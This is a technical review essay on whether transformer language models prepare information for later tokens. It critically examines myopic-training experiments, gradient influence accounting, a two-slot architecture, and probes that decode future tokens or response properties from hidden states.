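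That starting point could distort the measured gap in either direction. Myopic training withholds the signal that maintained a pre-cached feature but doesn't remove the feature, which may survive if nothing else takes its place. The gap would then be too small. If such features fade, later positions lose an input they relied on, and the model needs further training to adapt. A dataset too small to train a large model from scratch may also be too small for this adaptation, which would make the gap too large. This overestimate could easily be larger in bigger models, which would produce the reported trend even if the benefit of pre-caching were the same at every size.

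The training settings also changed with size. The learning rate was $4\times10^{-4}$ for the two smallest models and $1.2\times10^{-4}$ for those from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, so the trend begins where the learning rate drops. The number of sequences per update fell from 512 to 64, which gave the largest model eight times as many updates as the smallest. These changes can't explain the whole trend, because the gap also widened from the 70-million to the 160-million model and from the 1-billion to the 1.4-billion model, and the settings were identical within each pair.

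A real effect of scale is plausible. Rofin and colleagues argue that without pre-caching, training cannot directly favor circuits that need several layers of attention unless each step also helps predict the next token. Larger models generally have more layers, so they have more such circuits to lose. They may also gain more from using earlier tokens, and without a bigram baseline for Pythia, we can't tell whether the gap grew faster than that gain.

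The Pythia runs are suggestive, but training myopic models of several sizes from random weights would be a much better test. The runs date from 2024, and their largest model is far smaller than today's leading systems, so extending the trend to those systems is speculation.

### A circuit that doesn't form, and a large gap on children's stories

In 2026, Rofin and colleagues trained myopic models of their own. One of their tasks, Conditioned Majority, tests whether a myopic model can learn a circuit like the one behind induction heads. A sequence begins with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. The remaining ten tokens come from whichever token most often followed "A" in the first half, or from several tokens if there is a tie. After

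A B C A B A C B A B

the answer is B, because B followed "A" three times and C only once.

The natural solution takes two layers. In layer 1, each position records whether the token before it was "A". In layer 2, the answering position attends to the marked positions and counts the tokens there. The marks don't help predict the random tokens of the first half, so only later losses train the model to make them in that half.

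As a control, Rofin and colleagues used Majority, a simpler task where the answer is the most frequent token overall and one layer of attention is enough. They trained two-layer models with ten random seeds per condition and measured accuracy on the first answer token.

| Task | Ordinary | Myopic |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 0.76 |

The perfect score on Majority shows that myopic models can still learn to use attention to gather information from earlier positions when the gradient is blocked. But they couldn't learn a two-step circuit whose first step has no immediate use. The 76% they scored without it is well above blind guessing, so they had probably found a partial clue, perhaps that a token which is common overall is also more likely to have followed "A".

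The myopic models did not benefit from circuit sharing, in which the second half of the sequence would have taught the shared weights to make the marks. Rofin and colleagues also trained versions with separate weights for the two halves, which rules out that kind of transfer, and the myopic accuracy was again 0.76.

For text, Rofin and colleagues used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. Over ten seeds, the ordinary models reached a loss of 2.53 ± 0.10 and the myopic models 3.29 ± 0.02. The gap of 0.76 means that the myopic models gave the correct next token less than half as much probability as the ordinary models did, again as a geometric average. They conclude that pre-caching is necessary for this task.

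Probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model, so basic grammar doesn't seem to account for the difference. The myopic models probably lacked something less local than these features.

### Why 0.76 on stories and only 0.12 on web text?

The TinyStories gap is more than six times as large as GPT-2's. Both experiments used sequences of 64 tokens, so length doesn't explain this, but nearly everything else about them differed.

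| | Wu and colleagues | Rofin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 12 layers, 768 dimensions | 4 layers, 128 dimensions |
| Text | MS MARCO | TinyStories |
| Distinct training sequences | 4.6 million | 256,000 |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 4 |
| Updates | about 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Where the gradient stops | Before the key and value matrices | After the key and value matrices |
| Myopia gap | 0.12 | 0.76 |

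Where the gradient stops could matter a great deal. In the version that Rofin and colleagues describe, the key and value matrices learn only through each position's attention to itself. Later positions can still learn to match the existing keys with their queries and to use the values they receive. But no loss trains the keys to make a token easy for later positions to attend to, or the values to carry information that is useful there.

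If this handicap accounts for much of the 0.76, then that number reflects more than pre-caching as Wu and colleagues define it, because they count the key and value matrices as part of the position that attends. This is a hypothesis, since neither paper trains the same model with both versions. The handicap is less likely to explain the failure on Conditioned Majority, because under either version no later loss reaches the layer-1 computation that would mark the tokens after "A".

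The short training run could also explain some of the gap. If myopic models learn more slowly, a comparison after 1,000 updates partly measures learning speed, and the gap might shrink with more training. Rofin and colleagues report that the myopic loss was much higher from very early in training, which fits both slow learning and a permanent deficit. Their myopic run on the board game Othello was also much less stable than the ordinary one, which would inflate the gap if it left the myopic model further from its optimum.

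The text may also contribute. Children's stories mention the same few characters and objects repeatedly, so predicting them well may depend heavily on circuits that find and continue earlier patterns. Myopic training hampers those circuits unless their first step also helps predict the next token. Running GPT-2 on TinyStories would test this directly.

The layers of the TinyStories model contain only about 0.8 million weights, fewer than the smallest Pythia model has. If the myopia gap depended mainly on model size, and grew with it as the Pythia runs suggest, TinyStories should have produced a very small gap. Both sets of results can be right only if differences in the text, the training or the implementation can outweigh a large difference in size. A figure for the myopia gap of language models is therefore not worth quoting without these details.

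### What a small average can hide

Even taken at face value, GPT-2's gap of 0.12 is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in ordinary text may need no preparation. If the myopic model's loss were 6 higher on 2% of tokens and unchanged on the rest, the average gap would still be 0.12. A difference of 6 means that the myopic model gives the correct token about 1/400 of the probability that the ordinary model gives it, so a model would need pre-caching to predict those tokens well.

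The multiplication results show that this worry is plausible. With the same architecture, myopic training raised the loss on web text by 0.12 and cut accuracy on four-digit by eight-digit multiplication from 99% to 26%. In a text corpus with only a little arithmetic, a drop that large would barely change the average loss.

A defender of the breadcrumbs reading can reply that the claim was never about every task. Wu and colleagues define pre-caching as a property of an architecture and a dataset together, so a small gap on web text doesn't conflict with a large one on multiplication. The small average gap also limits how common large effects can be. If myopic training improved the loss on no token, at most 12% of tokens could have a loss that is higher by 1 or more. The actual share could exceed 12%, because the position-by-position losses show that the myopic model does better on some early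 tokens, which partly offsets its worse results elsewhere.

The reply supports the claim about typical text but does little to show that it holds where planning would matter most. Wu and colleagues looked beyond average loss for the Pythia models by also testing them on several language benchmarks, but they broke down GPT-2's loss by position, not by kind of token. A token-by-token comparison of the ordinary and myopic models, with separate results for repeated names, closing brackets and the results of calculations, would show whether the 0.12 difference in loss is spread thinly or concentrated in a few places.

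## Tracing a feature to the losses that formed it

The myopia gap is a single number for a whole model, so it doesn't identify the features that later losses helped to build. Rofin and colleagues developed a method for studying one feature at a time. The method splits every training update by the source of its signal and measures how far each part moved the feature towards its final form.

A feature here is a direction in the hidden state, given by a vector $w$. Its value at position $i$ after layer $k$ is the dot product $w\cdot r$, where $r$ is the hidden state at that point. For example, one feature might have a high value whenever the previous token is "cat". In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", its value would be high at "sat".

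### Three parts of one gradient

The split reuses the detaching trick from myopic training, but at a single place. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and let $\bar\ell_j$ be the same loss when the program treats the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $k$ as a constant. The two losses are equal, but $\bar\ell_j$ sends no gradient through that hidden state. Subtracting one gradient from the other leaves exactly the signal that passed through it:

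$$\text{direct}=\nabla_\theta\ell_i-\nabla_\theta\bar\ell_i,\qquad \text{pre-cached}=\sum_{j>i}\big(\nabla_\theta\ell_j-\nabla_\theta\bar\ell_j\big),\qquad \text{shared}=\sum_j\nabla_\theta\bar\ell_j .$$

For a feature at "sat", the direct part comes from the prediction made at "sat". The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use the hidden state at "sat" through attention. The shared part comes from every path that doesn't pass through that hidden state, but it can still change the feature through circuit sharing.

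Suppose one weight gets a gradient of 0.1 from the losses before "sat", 0.5 from the loss at "sat" and 0.9 from the later losses, for a total of 1.5. Detaching the hidden state at "sat" changes these to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The direct part is the drop of 0.3 in the gradient from the loss at "sat", the pre-cached part is the drop of 0.2 in the gradient from the later losses, and the shared part is the 1.0 that remains. The three parts always add up to the full gradient.

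They don't match the grid that Wu and colleagues use, though, which affects how to interpret the results. If attention has brought information from "cat" into the hidden state at "sat", the loss at "sat" also trains the computation at "cat". This is an off-diagonal term in the grid, but it counts as direct for the feature at "sat".

The shared part can also include preparation for later tokens at the position being studied. Attention in layer $k$ reads hidden states from after layer $k-1$, so a later loss can train the lower layers at "sat" along a path that doesn't pass through the hidden state after layer $k$. The split counts this training as "shared". A large shared part therefore doesn't prove that the weights learned the feature at other positions.

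### Separate weights before and after a chosen position

Myopic training removes the pre-cached part. To remove circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues choose a position $m$ and train one set of weights for the positions before it and another for the positions after it. The later positions still read the earlier keys and values, and gradients from their losses still flow back through attention. The first set of weights can therefore still learn to compute features for later positions, but it no longer acquires features just because later positions use the same weights. If training is also myopic, nothing after $m$ can affect the first set.

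The experiments covered all four combinations of pre-caching and circuit sharing, each either present or removed, on Majority and Conditioned Majority, the two toy tasks whose first half is random. Probes were used to recover two features, the most frequent token so far and whether the preceding token was "A". Neither has an immediate use in the first half. The probes recovered both features least reliably from models with pre-caching and circuit sharing both removed, and more reliably when either one was restored.

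On Conditioned Majority, circuit sharing thus made the mark on tokens after "A" easier to read in myopic models, even though it didn't help them solve the task.

### Crediting each part over a whole training run

Removing part of the gradient produces a different model. To learn what formed a feature in an ordinary model, Rofin and colleagues leave training unchanged and record how much each part of the gradient contributes to the feature.

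They train the model once and fit linear probes, which supply the directions $w$. Then they train it again from the same random seed with the data in the same order, so that the second run retraces the first. This time they already know where each feature will end up, and can check at every step which part of the gradient is taking it there. (Saving every gradient from the first run would make the second unnecessary, but it would take an enormous amount of disk space.)

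The distance still to go is the feature mismatch. With $\theta$ for the current weights and $\theta^*$ for the final ones,

$$R(\theta)=\tfrac12\big(w\cdot r_\theta-w\cdot r_{\theta^*}\big)^2 .$$

The influence of a gradient part $G$ is the rate at which the mismatch changes along it:

$$I(G)=\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}R(\theta+\varepsilon G)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=\nabla_\theta R\cdot G .$$

Training steps go against the gradient, so a positive influence means that the step reduces the mismatch. The sum of the influences over all steps, multiplied by the step size, is approximately the mismatch at the start of training. A part's integrated influence is its share of that total.

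Suppose a feature's final value is 2 and its current value is 1, so the mismatch (half the squared difference) is 0.5. In the next step, the direct part raises the value by 0.10, the pre-cached part raises it by 0.05 and the shared part lowers it by 0.03. Their credits are the same amounts, 0.10, 0.05 and −0.03, which add up to 0.12. The mismatch falls by slightly less, about 0.113, because the credits are calculated as if the slope were constant during the step. Smaller steps reduce this error.

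Most training runs use Adam, an optimiser that averages recent gradients and divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. The division spoils a simple split. Parts of 3 and 1, each divided by its own size, would give an update of 2, while their sum of 4 divided by its own size gives 1. So Rofin and colleagues keep a separate running average for each part but divide all three by the measure for the total gradient. The parts then add up exactly to the update that Adam makes. (The paper's formula for Adam has the opposite sign from its formula for plain gradient descent. The reported results make sense only if positive means movement towards the final feature.)

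The accounts record how a feature formed in one run, but they don't show whether it would have formed without one of the signals. The direct and pre-cached signals may share the credit equally even if either could have built the feature alone. The method also gives credit only for movement along the final direction $w$, so an early signal that stored the same information along another direction gets none.

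The toy tasks offer a partial check because their right answers are known. On Majority, influence on the feature was mostly shared during the random half and switched at the tenth token, where the feature first helps with the next prediction. On Conditioned Majority with separate weights, the pre-cached part built the mark on tokens after "A", as it should. With ordinary shared weights, no clear pattern appeared. Rofin and colleagues suspect that this model had learned a less robust shortcut. If so, the task's right answer was less certain than they had assumed.

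### Board squares that don't affect the next move

Othello is a larger test where we can still work out exactly what information is needed to predict the next move. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and the position determines which moves are legal. Earlier researchers trained transformers on move lists alone and found that probes could recover the board from the hidden states. These models, known as OthelloGPT, represented the board incompletely, especially where different boards allowed the same next moves.

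Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer model of this kind on 5.12 million random games. They called an occupied square useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves on the current board, and useless otherwise. A square that is useless on one board may well matter later in the game. Probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the difference grew with depth.

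They then computed integrated influence for the 16 central squares at every fourth turn. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the interval for the direct part includes zero, as expected if recording them doesn't help predict the next move. The other two parts are clearly positive, which explains why the model records these squares at all, and the missing direct part explains why it records them less well.

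The pre-cached part is real but small. At the midpoints of the intervals, the useless squares get about 6.4 from the shared part, 1.8 from the pre-cached part and −1.0 from the direct part, so the shared part makes up nearly 90% of the total. Some of the shared part is probably true circuit sharing, since a square that is useless now is useful at other turns and the model uses the same weights at every turn. But the shared part also includes later losses that reach the lower layers at the same position. The published figures don't separate the two, so later losses could contribute well over 1.8.

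The other column is also odd, because the pre-cached interval for useful squares includes zero even though later moves depend on those squares too. The direct signal may have largely formed these features before the pre-cached signal could contribute, but nobody has tested this.

All of these figures come from one training run, so the intervals can't reflect variation between runs. Rofin and colleagues also found that the influences were noisy from turn to turn. The direct part seemed to shrink relative to the pre-cached part late in the game, but they say it would take more experiments to draw firm conclusions about this.

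### Grammar and story position

In the TinyStories models, where myopic training raised the loss by 0.76, Rofin and colleagues traced 21 features. Ten were common parts of speech, ten were common grammatical relations, and the last was the token's position in the original story, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. The model sees only a 64-token excerpt that starts at a random point, so it has to infer this position from the content.

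They measured influence at positions 30 to 39, which leaves at least 24 later positions to send a signal back. For parts of speech and grammatical relations, direct influence was clearly larger than pre-cached influence in all four layers. This agrees with the earlier finding that probes recover these features about equally well from myopic models. Two different methods suggest that a model can learn simple grammar from next-token losses alone.

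The results for story position were different. The pre-cached influence was larger than the direct influence in layers 2 and 3. The direct influence was larger in layers 1 and 4, though the difference in layer 4 was barely statistically significant. The pre-cached influence also appeared only partway through training, which suggests that a circuit that uses the feature had begun to form by then.

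It makes sense that a model would store how far a story has progressed, since this slightly affects many later words. But this is one of 21 features, and the experiment doesn't show that it accounts for much of the 0.76, so most of what the myopic models were missing is still unidentified.

### A ratio for finished models

Tracing influence requires a second training run with extra gradient calculations at every step, which is out of the question for a large model. For finished models, Rofin and colleagues propose a substitute. Remove the feature at position $i$ and measure how much the prediction at each position changes. If $d_j$ is the change at position $j$, the ratio is

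$$Q(w)=\frac{\sum_{j>i}d_j}{d_i} .$$

KL divergence measures the change. It is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The text stays fixed, so any effect on later predictions must pass through the key-value cache.

Suppose removing a feature at "sat" changes the prediction there by 0.02 and the later predictions by 0.06 in total. Then $Q=3$, and most of the feature's effect is on later predictions. If the changes are 0.20 and 0.02 instead, $Q=0.1$.

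When the feature is missing from an otherwise finished model, the losses rise, and their gradients push to restore it. A short derivation shows that $Q$ approximates the pre-cached influence divided by the direct influence at that moment. The derivation assumes that the loss changes linearly with the size of the edit and that the model's probabilities match the data perfectly, neither of which is quite true.

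So $Q$ estimates which losses would rebuild the feature if it disappeared now, and these may differ from the losses that built it originally. For example, a feature might form early in training because it helps predict the next token. Later positions might then come to rely on it, after which a better feature replaces it for predicting the next token. At the end of training its $Q$ would be high, even though only the direct loss formed it.

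$Q$ also leaves out the shared part, which made up nearly 90% of the influence on useless squares in Othello. For a feature like that, $Q$ would compare only the two smaller parts.

### Code features at both extremes

Rofin and colleagues applied the ratio to Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. They took their features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Their autoencoder has 16,384 directions and reads the hidden state after layer 15. For each feature, they collected varied texts that activate it strongly, set the feature to zero at the token where it was strongest, and compared predictions with and without this change over ten further tokens. They discarded features that had little effect on any prediction, which left 14,565.

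The distribution of $Q$ peaks roughly between 0.1 and 1, so a typical feature affects the next prediction more than all the later ones in the window combined. The highest value, about 13,711, belongs to a feature for class and method definitions in program code, and the lowest, 0.002, belongs to one for references to scripts and stylesheets in web pages.

Code features dominate both ends of the list. To test this pattern, Rofin and colleagues used a language model to sort the features into formal (code, mathematics, syntax or text structure) and other, based on short descriptions written by another model. The standard deviation of $\ln Q$ was 1.63 for formal features and 1.23 for the rest, so one standard deviation multiplies or divides $Q$ by about 5 for formal features and by about 3.4 for the others.

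They also steered the model by adding each feature at every token while it wrote 64 short samples from scratch. Steering with high-$Q$ features produced more code and punctuation than average, while low-$Q$ features had no comparable effect.

Their explanation is that formal text needs pre-caching because reading it resembles running a small machine, such as one that tracks nested brackets. This is reasonable and fits the multiplication result. But a ratio also gets large when its denominator is tiny, and many tokens in code are nearly certain. After an opening keyword, removing a feature may barely change the next prediction because there is only one sensible continuation.

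Rofin and colleagues average $Q$ over texts, which makes this worse. Take two texts where a feature's later effect is 0.06. If its immediate effect is 0.02 in one and 0.00006 in the other, the ratios are 3 and 1,000, and their average is about 500. Dividing the total later effect by the total immediate effect gives about 6. I would trust the ordering of features in the middle of the range more than any value in the thousands.

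### What the look-ahead correlation supports

Wu and colleagues proposed that pre-caching might explain why probes can predict tokens several steps ahead. If pre-caching is the reason, the features these probes rely on should tend to have a high $Q$. Rofin and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 by training linear maps from the hidden state to tokens up to five steps ahead. They then measured how close each feature's direction is to the directions a map is most sensitive to.

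The correlation with $Q$ was negative at every distance, so the features that mainly affect later predictions contribute less to look-ahead. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis, and conclude that look-ahead arises because different positions need similar features, not because the model implicitly plans.

The result is evidence against the idea that a typical pre-cached feature is a guess at one of the next few words, but it doesn't establish the broader conclusion about planning. Each map is linear and reaches at most five tokens ahead, so it would miss a plan for a word at the end of a long line, or a plan that can only be decoded nonlinearly. The correlation over 14,565 features could also be negative even if a few of them encoded planned words. $Q$ describes the finished model, so a low value doesn't establish that a feature formed to help predict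 the next token.

A model can also prepare for later tokens without guessing a future word, as it does when it stores the record that induction heads read. If most pre-caching is of this kind, we would expect a negative correlation. Rofin and colleagues' heading for this experiment describes pre-caching and look-ahead as separate phenomena, which fits the evidence better than their appeal to breadcrumbs. As Wu and colleagues use the term, breadcrumbs means a small myopia gap, and the gap of 0.76 on TinyStories is not small.

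### Giving storage and prediction separate slots

Influence accounting can show whether losses at the current position or at later ones formed a feature, but not whether the two signals interfere with each other. Monea and colleagues address that question with a two-slot transformer they call State-Prediction Separation.

The extra slot makes the prediction. It holds the same learned dummy token each time, and only positions within the next 64 tokens can attend to it, so its training signal comes mostly from the present loss. The input slot stays in the cache permanently, so it also gets training signal from all later losses.

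To check that the signals really divide this way, they compared gradient sizes at different distances. For a slot $p$ at token $i$, the ratio is

$$r(p,k)=\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\theta_p}\ell_{i+k}\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_{\theta_p}\ell_i\rVert},$$

the length of the gradient from the loss $k$ tokens later, divided by the length of the gradient from the present loss. They averaged it over 8,000 slots of each kind, for distances up to 512 tokens. The input slots had a higher ratio than a standard transformer at every distance, and the extra slots had a lower one.

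That confirms the division of labour, but a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean a stronger signal from later losses. The input slot no longer makes a prediction, so its present-loss gradient may well be smaller. If that gradient falls from 2 to 1 while the later-loss gradient stays at 0.1, the ratio doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. The ratio also compares only the gradients' lengths, so it can't show whether the two signals compete by pushing the weights in opposing directions.

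The evidence for competition therefore depends on the losses. Monea and colleagues trained each design at five sizes on 20 billion tokens of educational web text, and added two controls for the effect of the extra slot.

*Delayed State* is the control described earlier. It has the same slots and the same amount of computation, and the extra slot does both jobs.

*2x Memory* keeps the keys and values of both slots permanently, which doubles the size of the cache.

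The table shows how much lower each design's loss was than a standard transformer's, in nats, the unit of all the text losses so far.

| Parameters | Separation | 2x Memory | Delayed State | Separation's lead over Delayed State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 131 million | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| 379 million | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.020 |
| 831 million | 0.067 | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.021 |
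| 1.678 billion | 0.068 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.020 |

The gain over the standard transformer rises with model size, and Monea and colleagues expect the trend to continue. But the last column is flat, and all of the growth also appears in Delayed State. Delayed State doesn't separate the two jobs, so the growth comes from the extra computation. Over this range, larger models don't seem to lose more than smaller ones by mixing the jobs.

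Delayed State has another disadvantage that could inflate the last column. Its permanent keys and values come from the dummy token's slot, which starts from the same vector everywhere, so in the first layer they can't identify the word. The separated design stores the slot that starts from the word's own vector. A further variant separates the jobs the other way round, storing the dummy slot and predicting from the input slot. It did worse than the original design at every window length, so which slot the model stores evidently matters, apart from any separation.

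2x Memory doesn't have this disadvantage, because it keeps the input slots too. The separated design still beat it, by 0.008 at the smallest size and by 0.019 to 0.025 at the others. The two controls have different weaknesses but give similar results, which makes a penalty of about 0.02 more believable than either control would alone. In a check with three random seeds at 131 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, the separated design beat Delayed State by 0.015 and 2x Memory by 0.016, and both differences were statistically significant.

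To test whether the models use what they store, Monea and colleagues limited the trained models to the permanent keys and values from the last 64 tokens. The loss rose 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in the separated models as in Delayed State. The separated models evidently rely more on their older stored state, as expected if training had made that state more useful. Late in a document, this ratio fell from about 2 at the smallest model size to about 1.3 at the largest. The handicap in the first layer could explain part of the difference between the separated models and Delayed State, because Delayed State's older entries hold less information to lose.

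The table's gains are measured between models trained on the same number of tokens, but separation nearly doubles the computation per token in the larger models. When Monea and colleagues compared the designs at equal training computation, the standard transformer was ahead by 0.045 at the smallest budget, and the separated design overtook it only at about $2\times10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. Below that point, using the computation for a larger standard model works better than adding a second slot.

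### Two estimates near 0.02

About 0.02 remains after the Delayed State control, which matches to two decimals the local myopia bonus that Wu and colleagues measured for GPT-2. The two results measure different things, so the second does not replicate the first.

The local myopia bonus holds the stored past fixed, so it leaves out any benefit from storing better information. In the separated design both jobs can improve, and the lead over Delayed State includes both improvements. Other things being equal, the lead should therefore be larger than the bonus. But Delayed State has an extra slot's worth of computation at every token, which may already ease the competition between the two jobs and so shrink the lead.

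The training setups also differed greatly. GPT-2 was trained on web-search passages of at most 64 tokens, with fewer than 300 million tokens in total. Monea and colleagues used educational text, contexts of 4,096 tokens and 20 billion training tokens. In a longer context, stored information can help predict many more later tokens, so the local myopia bonus could be quite different. Training a local myopic model against one of their standard transformers would show whether the match is more than a coincidence.

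Both figures point to a small average drop, about 2% of the probability on the correct token. Like the myopia gap, though, they are averages, so the drop could be much larger at a few tokens.

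## Decoding later tokens from one hidden state

A look-ahead probe works on a language model that is already trained, whereas myopic training and influence accounting both require training one, sometimes twice. The experimenter runs the model on many texts, saves the hidden state at one position in each, and trains a small second model, the probe, to predict a later token from that state alone. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the state contains information about the later token.

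### Four ways to decode a state

GPT-J-6B, an open language model, continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Future Lens* to ask whether the hidden state at "in" already contains "York", two tokens ahead. There are at least four ways to check.

*A linear map to the vocabulary* multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary:

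$$\hat p_{i+n}=\operatorname{softmax}(W_n h_i).$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after a chosen layer, and $n$ is the number of tokens ahead, with $n=1$ for the next token (Pal and colleagues start counting at 0). The score for "York" is high when the hidden state points in the direction given by the matrix's row for "York". The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each combination of layer and distance needs its own matrix. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 entries and its vocabulary has 50,400 tokens, so one matrix contains about 206 million weights.

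*A linear map to a later hidden state* takes a detour. It predicts the final hidden state that the model will have at "New", and the model's own output matrix $U$ converts that prediction into probabilities:

$$\hat h_{i+n-1}=A_n h_i,\qquad \hat p_{i+n}=\operatorname{softmax}(U\hat h_{i+n-1}).$$

The probe doesn't have to learn the vocabulary again, so $A_n$ needs only about 17 million weights.

*A small neural network* puts a nonlinear step between two matrices, as in $W_b\max(0,W_a h_i)$, so it can find information that no single direction contains. Suppose two entries of the hidden state are each +1 or −1 at random, and the later token is "York" when they are equal and "Zealand" when they differ. No weighted sum of the two entries separates the cases, so a linear probe can't reliably predict the token, while a network with four hidden units always can. But in this example the model has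 stored only the two values, and the probe combines them to get the token.

*A learned prompt* uses the language model itself as the decoder. A second run of GPT-J starts from ten trained vectors instead of words. At the chosen layer, the program replaces the hidden state at the last of these vectors with the one saved at "in", and the run continues from there. To test for "York", the program appends "New" and reads the prediction at that position. Training adjusts only the ten vectors, not GPT-J's weights, to make the second run's predictions match the original ones as closely as possible. Pal and colleagues also tried fixed prompts such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", which need no training.

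### Where the figure of 48% comes from

Pal and colleagues trained the linear maps on 100,000 token positions from the Pile, GPT-J's training data, and the learned prompts on 10,000. They tested all methods on another 1,000 positions. Accuracy is the share of positions where the decoder's top token matches GPT-J's.

| Method | Receives the tokens in between | Token after next ($n=2$), layer 14 | Fourth token ahead ($n=4$), best layer |
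|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | No | about 25% | 14.7% |
| Linear map to a later hidden state | No | about 25% | 15.8% |
| Fixed prompt | Yes | about 20% | 36.5% |
| Learned prompt | Yes | just over 48% | 46.9% |

(The approximate figures combine the published results for short and long tokens according to how common each kind is.)

The often-quoted 48% is the learned prompt's accuracy for the token after next, at layer 14 of 28. It is not the share of later tokens that can be decoded from one hidden state alone, because the learned prompt also has the token in between, as the second column of the table shows. When it predicts "York", for example, it has both the hidden state from "in" and the word "New", and a good language model would often guess "York" from "New" alone.

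The problem is visible in the fixed prompt's accuracy, which is much higher for the fourth token than for the second, even though the hidden state is unlikely to contain more information about the fourth. By the fourth token, the run has already received three real tokens of the continuation. The linear maps receive none of these tokens, and their accuracy falls with distance, as expected.

Pal and colleagues compared the learned prompt with a bigram model built from 900,000 documents, which was right 20.1% of the time at $n=2$. GPT-J is a far better language model than a bigram model, so the difference between 48% and 20% overstates what the hidden state contributes. A fair baseline would keep the ten vectors and the tokens in between but insert a hidden state from an unrelated text. The linear maps are cleaner evidence, and they beat the bigram model by only about five points. Their true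 margin may be larger, because the bigram model uses the token just before its target, which is not available to the linear maps, and because 100,000 examples are very few for a matrix with 206 million weights.

The test positions were also easier than ordinary text. Pal and colleagues kept only those where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and such passages tend to be predictable further ahead too. At $n=2$, the learned prompt's accuracy rose from 26% where the model's confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. Many of the targets took little foresight to predict. About 18% were lower-case fragments with no space before them, such as "ension", which mostly finish a word already begun, and another 17% were punctuation.

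How accuracy varies by layer is more informative. For the next token, accuracy peaks at the last layer. For tokens further ahead, the learned prompt is most accurate around the middle layers. Later positions can't read the last layer's output, so we would expect this pattern if the model stored information for them. We would also expect it if the upper layers removed everything except the next-token prediction.

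"New York" looks like a case of breadcrumbs. To predict "New" with confidence, GPT-J presumably has to represent the city, which also gives it "York" without extra computation. But names don't explain all of the results. The learned prompt was slightly less accurate on names that span several tokens than on the rest (44% at $n=2$ and 37% at $n=4$).

### Properties of a whole response

A few tokens ahead, it is hard to distinguish preparation from finishing a phrase. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, therefore tried to decode properties of an entire response before the model had written any of it. They saved the hidden state at the end of the prompt, let the model respond, and trained small neural networks to predict one of six properties from the saved state:

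- the length of the response in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which of four kinds of animal appears in a story
- which of five options the model picks after first explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question is correct
- whether its verdict on a statement agrees with the facts

The study used four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters and the base models they were built from. The probes did better than chance on every property, and better on the chat models than on the base models. Probe networks with at most 128 hidden units were enough. Within each of four model families, with sizes up to 72 billion parameters, the probes predicted better on larger models. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another, for example from one collection of short stories to a second, though less accurately.

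These results compare the probes with random guessing, which is a weak baseline because a probe can predict much about the response from the prompt alone. A problem with many conditions takes more steps to solve, and an obscure medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, the story opens with a girl going for a walk, and the model continues with a group of birds in a park. A probe could guess "bird" from a hidden state that represents only a girl on a walk, because it can learn from the training examples which animals go with which openings. Testing on a second dataset doesn't remove this weakness, because complicated problems need more steps in both datasets.

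Dong and colleagues tracked two of the properties, the animal and the correctness of the answer, through the response. Probe accuracy started high, dropped in the middle and recovered towards the end. They suggest that the model first outlines the response, then focuses on local wording, and finally determines the details. But they used probes trained at the prompt for all the later positions, so accuracy may have dropped because the model stores the same information along different directions in the middle of the response. Training a new probe at each position would show whether this explains the drop.

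Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own responses. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual length, the chat models' estimates were a little better, and the probes did far better than both. They conclude that the hidden states contain more information than the models can report. But the comparison was uneven, because the probes had trained on labelled examples of each model's responses and the chat models had none.

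### Decoding the coming paragraph as text

A probe for one property can detect only that property. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode the whole next paragraph from the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the blank line between two paragraphs. They built two decoders. One, which requires no training, inserts the states into an otherwise empty run of the same model, which then generates text. The other is a linear map from the states to the 1,024 numbers into which SONAR, a separate system, compresses a passage. SONAR can expand these numbers back into text.

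The baselines are the best part of the design because they let us express the result in tokens. One run has no inserted states and shows what the model writes with no information. Other runs give the model the first one, five or ten tokens of the real paragraph. A run with the full context shows how closely the model matches the real paragraph when it writes it a second time, which isn't exact because generation is partly random.

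| What the text comes from | Average similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Empty run | 0.20 |
| Hidden states inserted into an empty run | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map to SONAR | 0.55 |
| Full context | 0.82 |

So the states at the blank line are roughly as informative as five tokens of the coming paragraph. Most of that information concerns the paragraph's subject. A language model judged 76% of the linear map's paragraphs to be at least in a related subject area, but only 3% to share details with some supporting facts. With the inserted states, the figures were 43% and 15%. Attempts to decode an outline of the whole response from the end of the prompt recovered little beyond the general subject.

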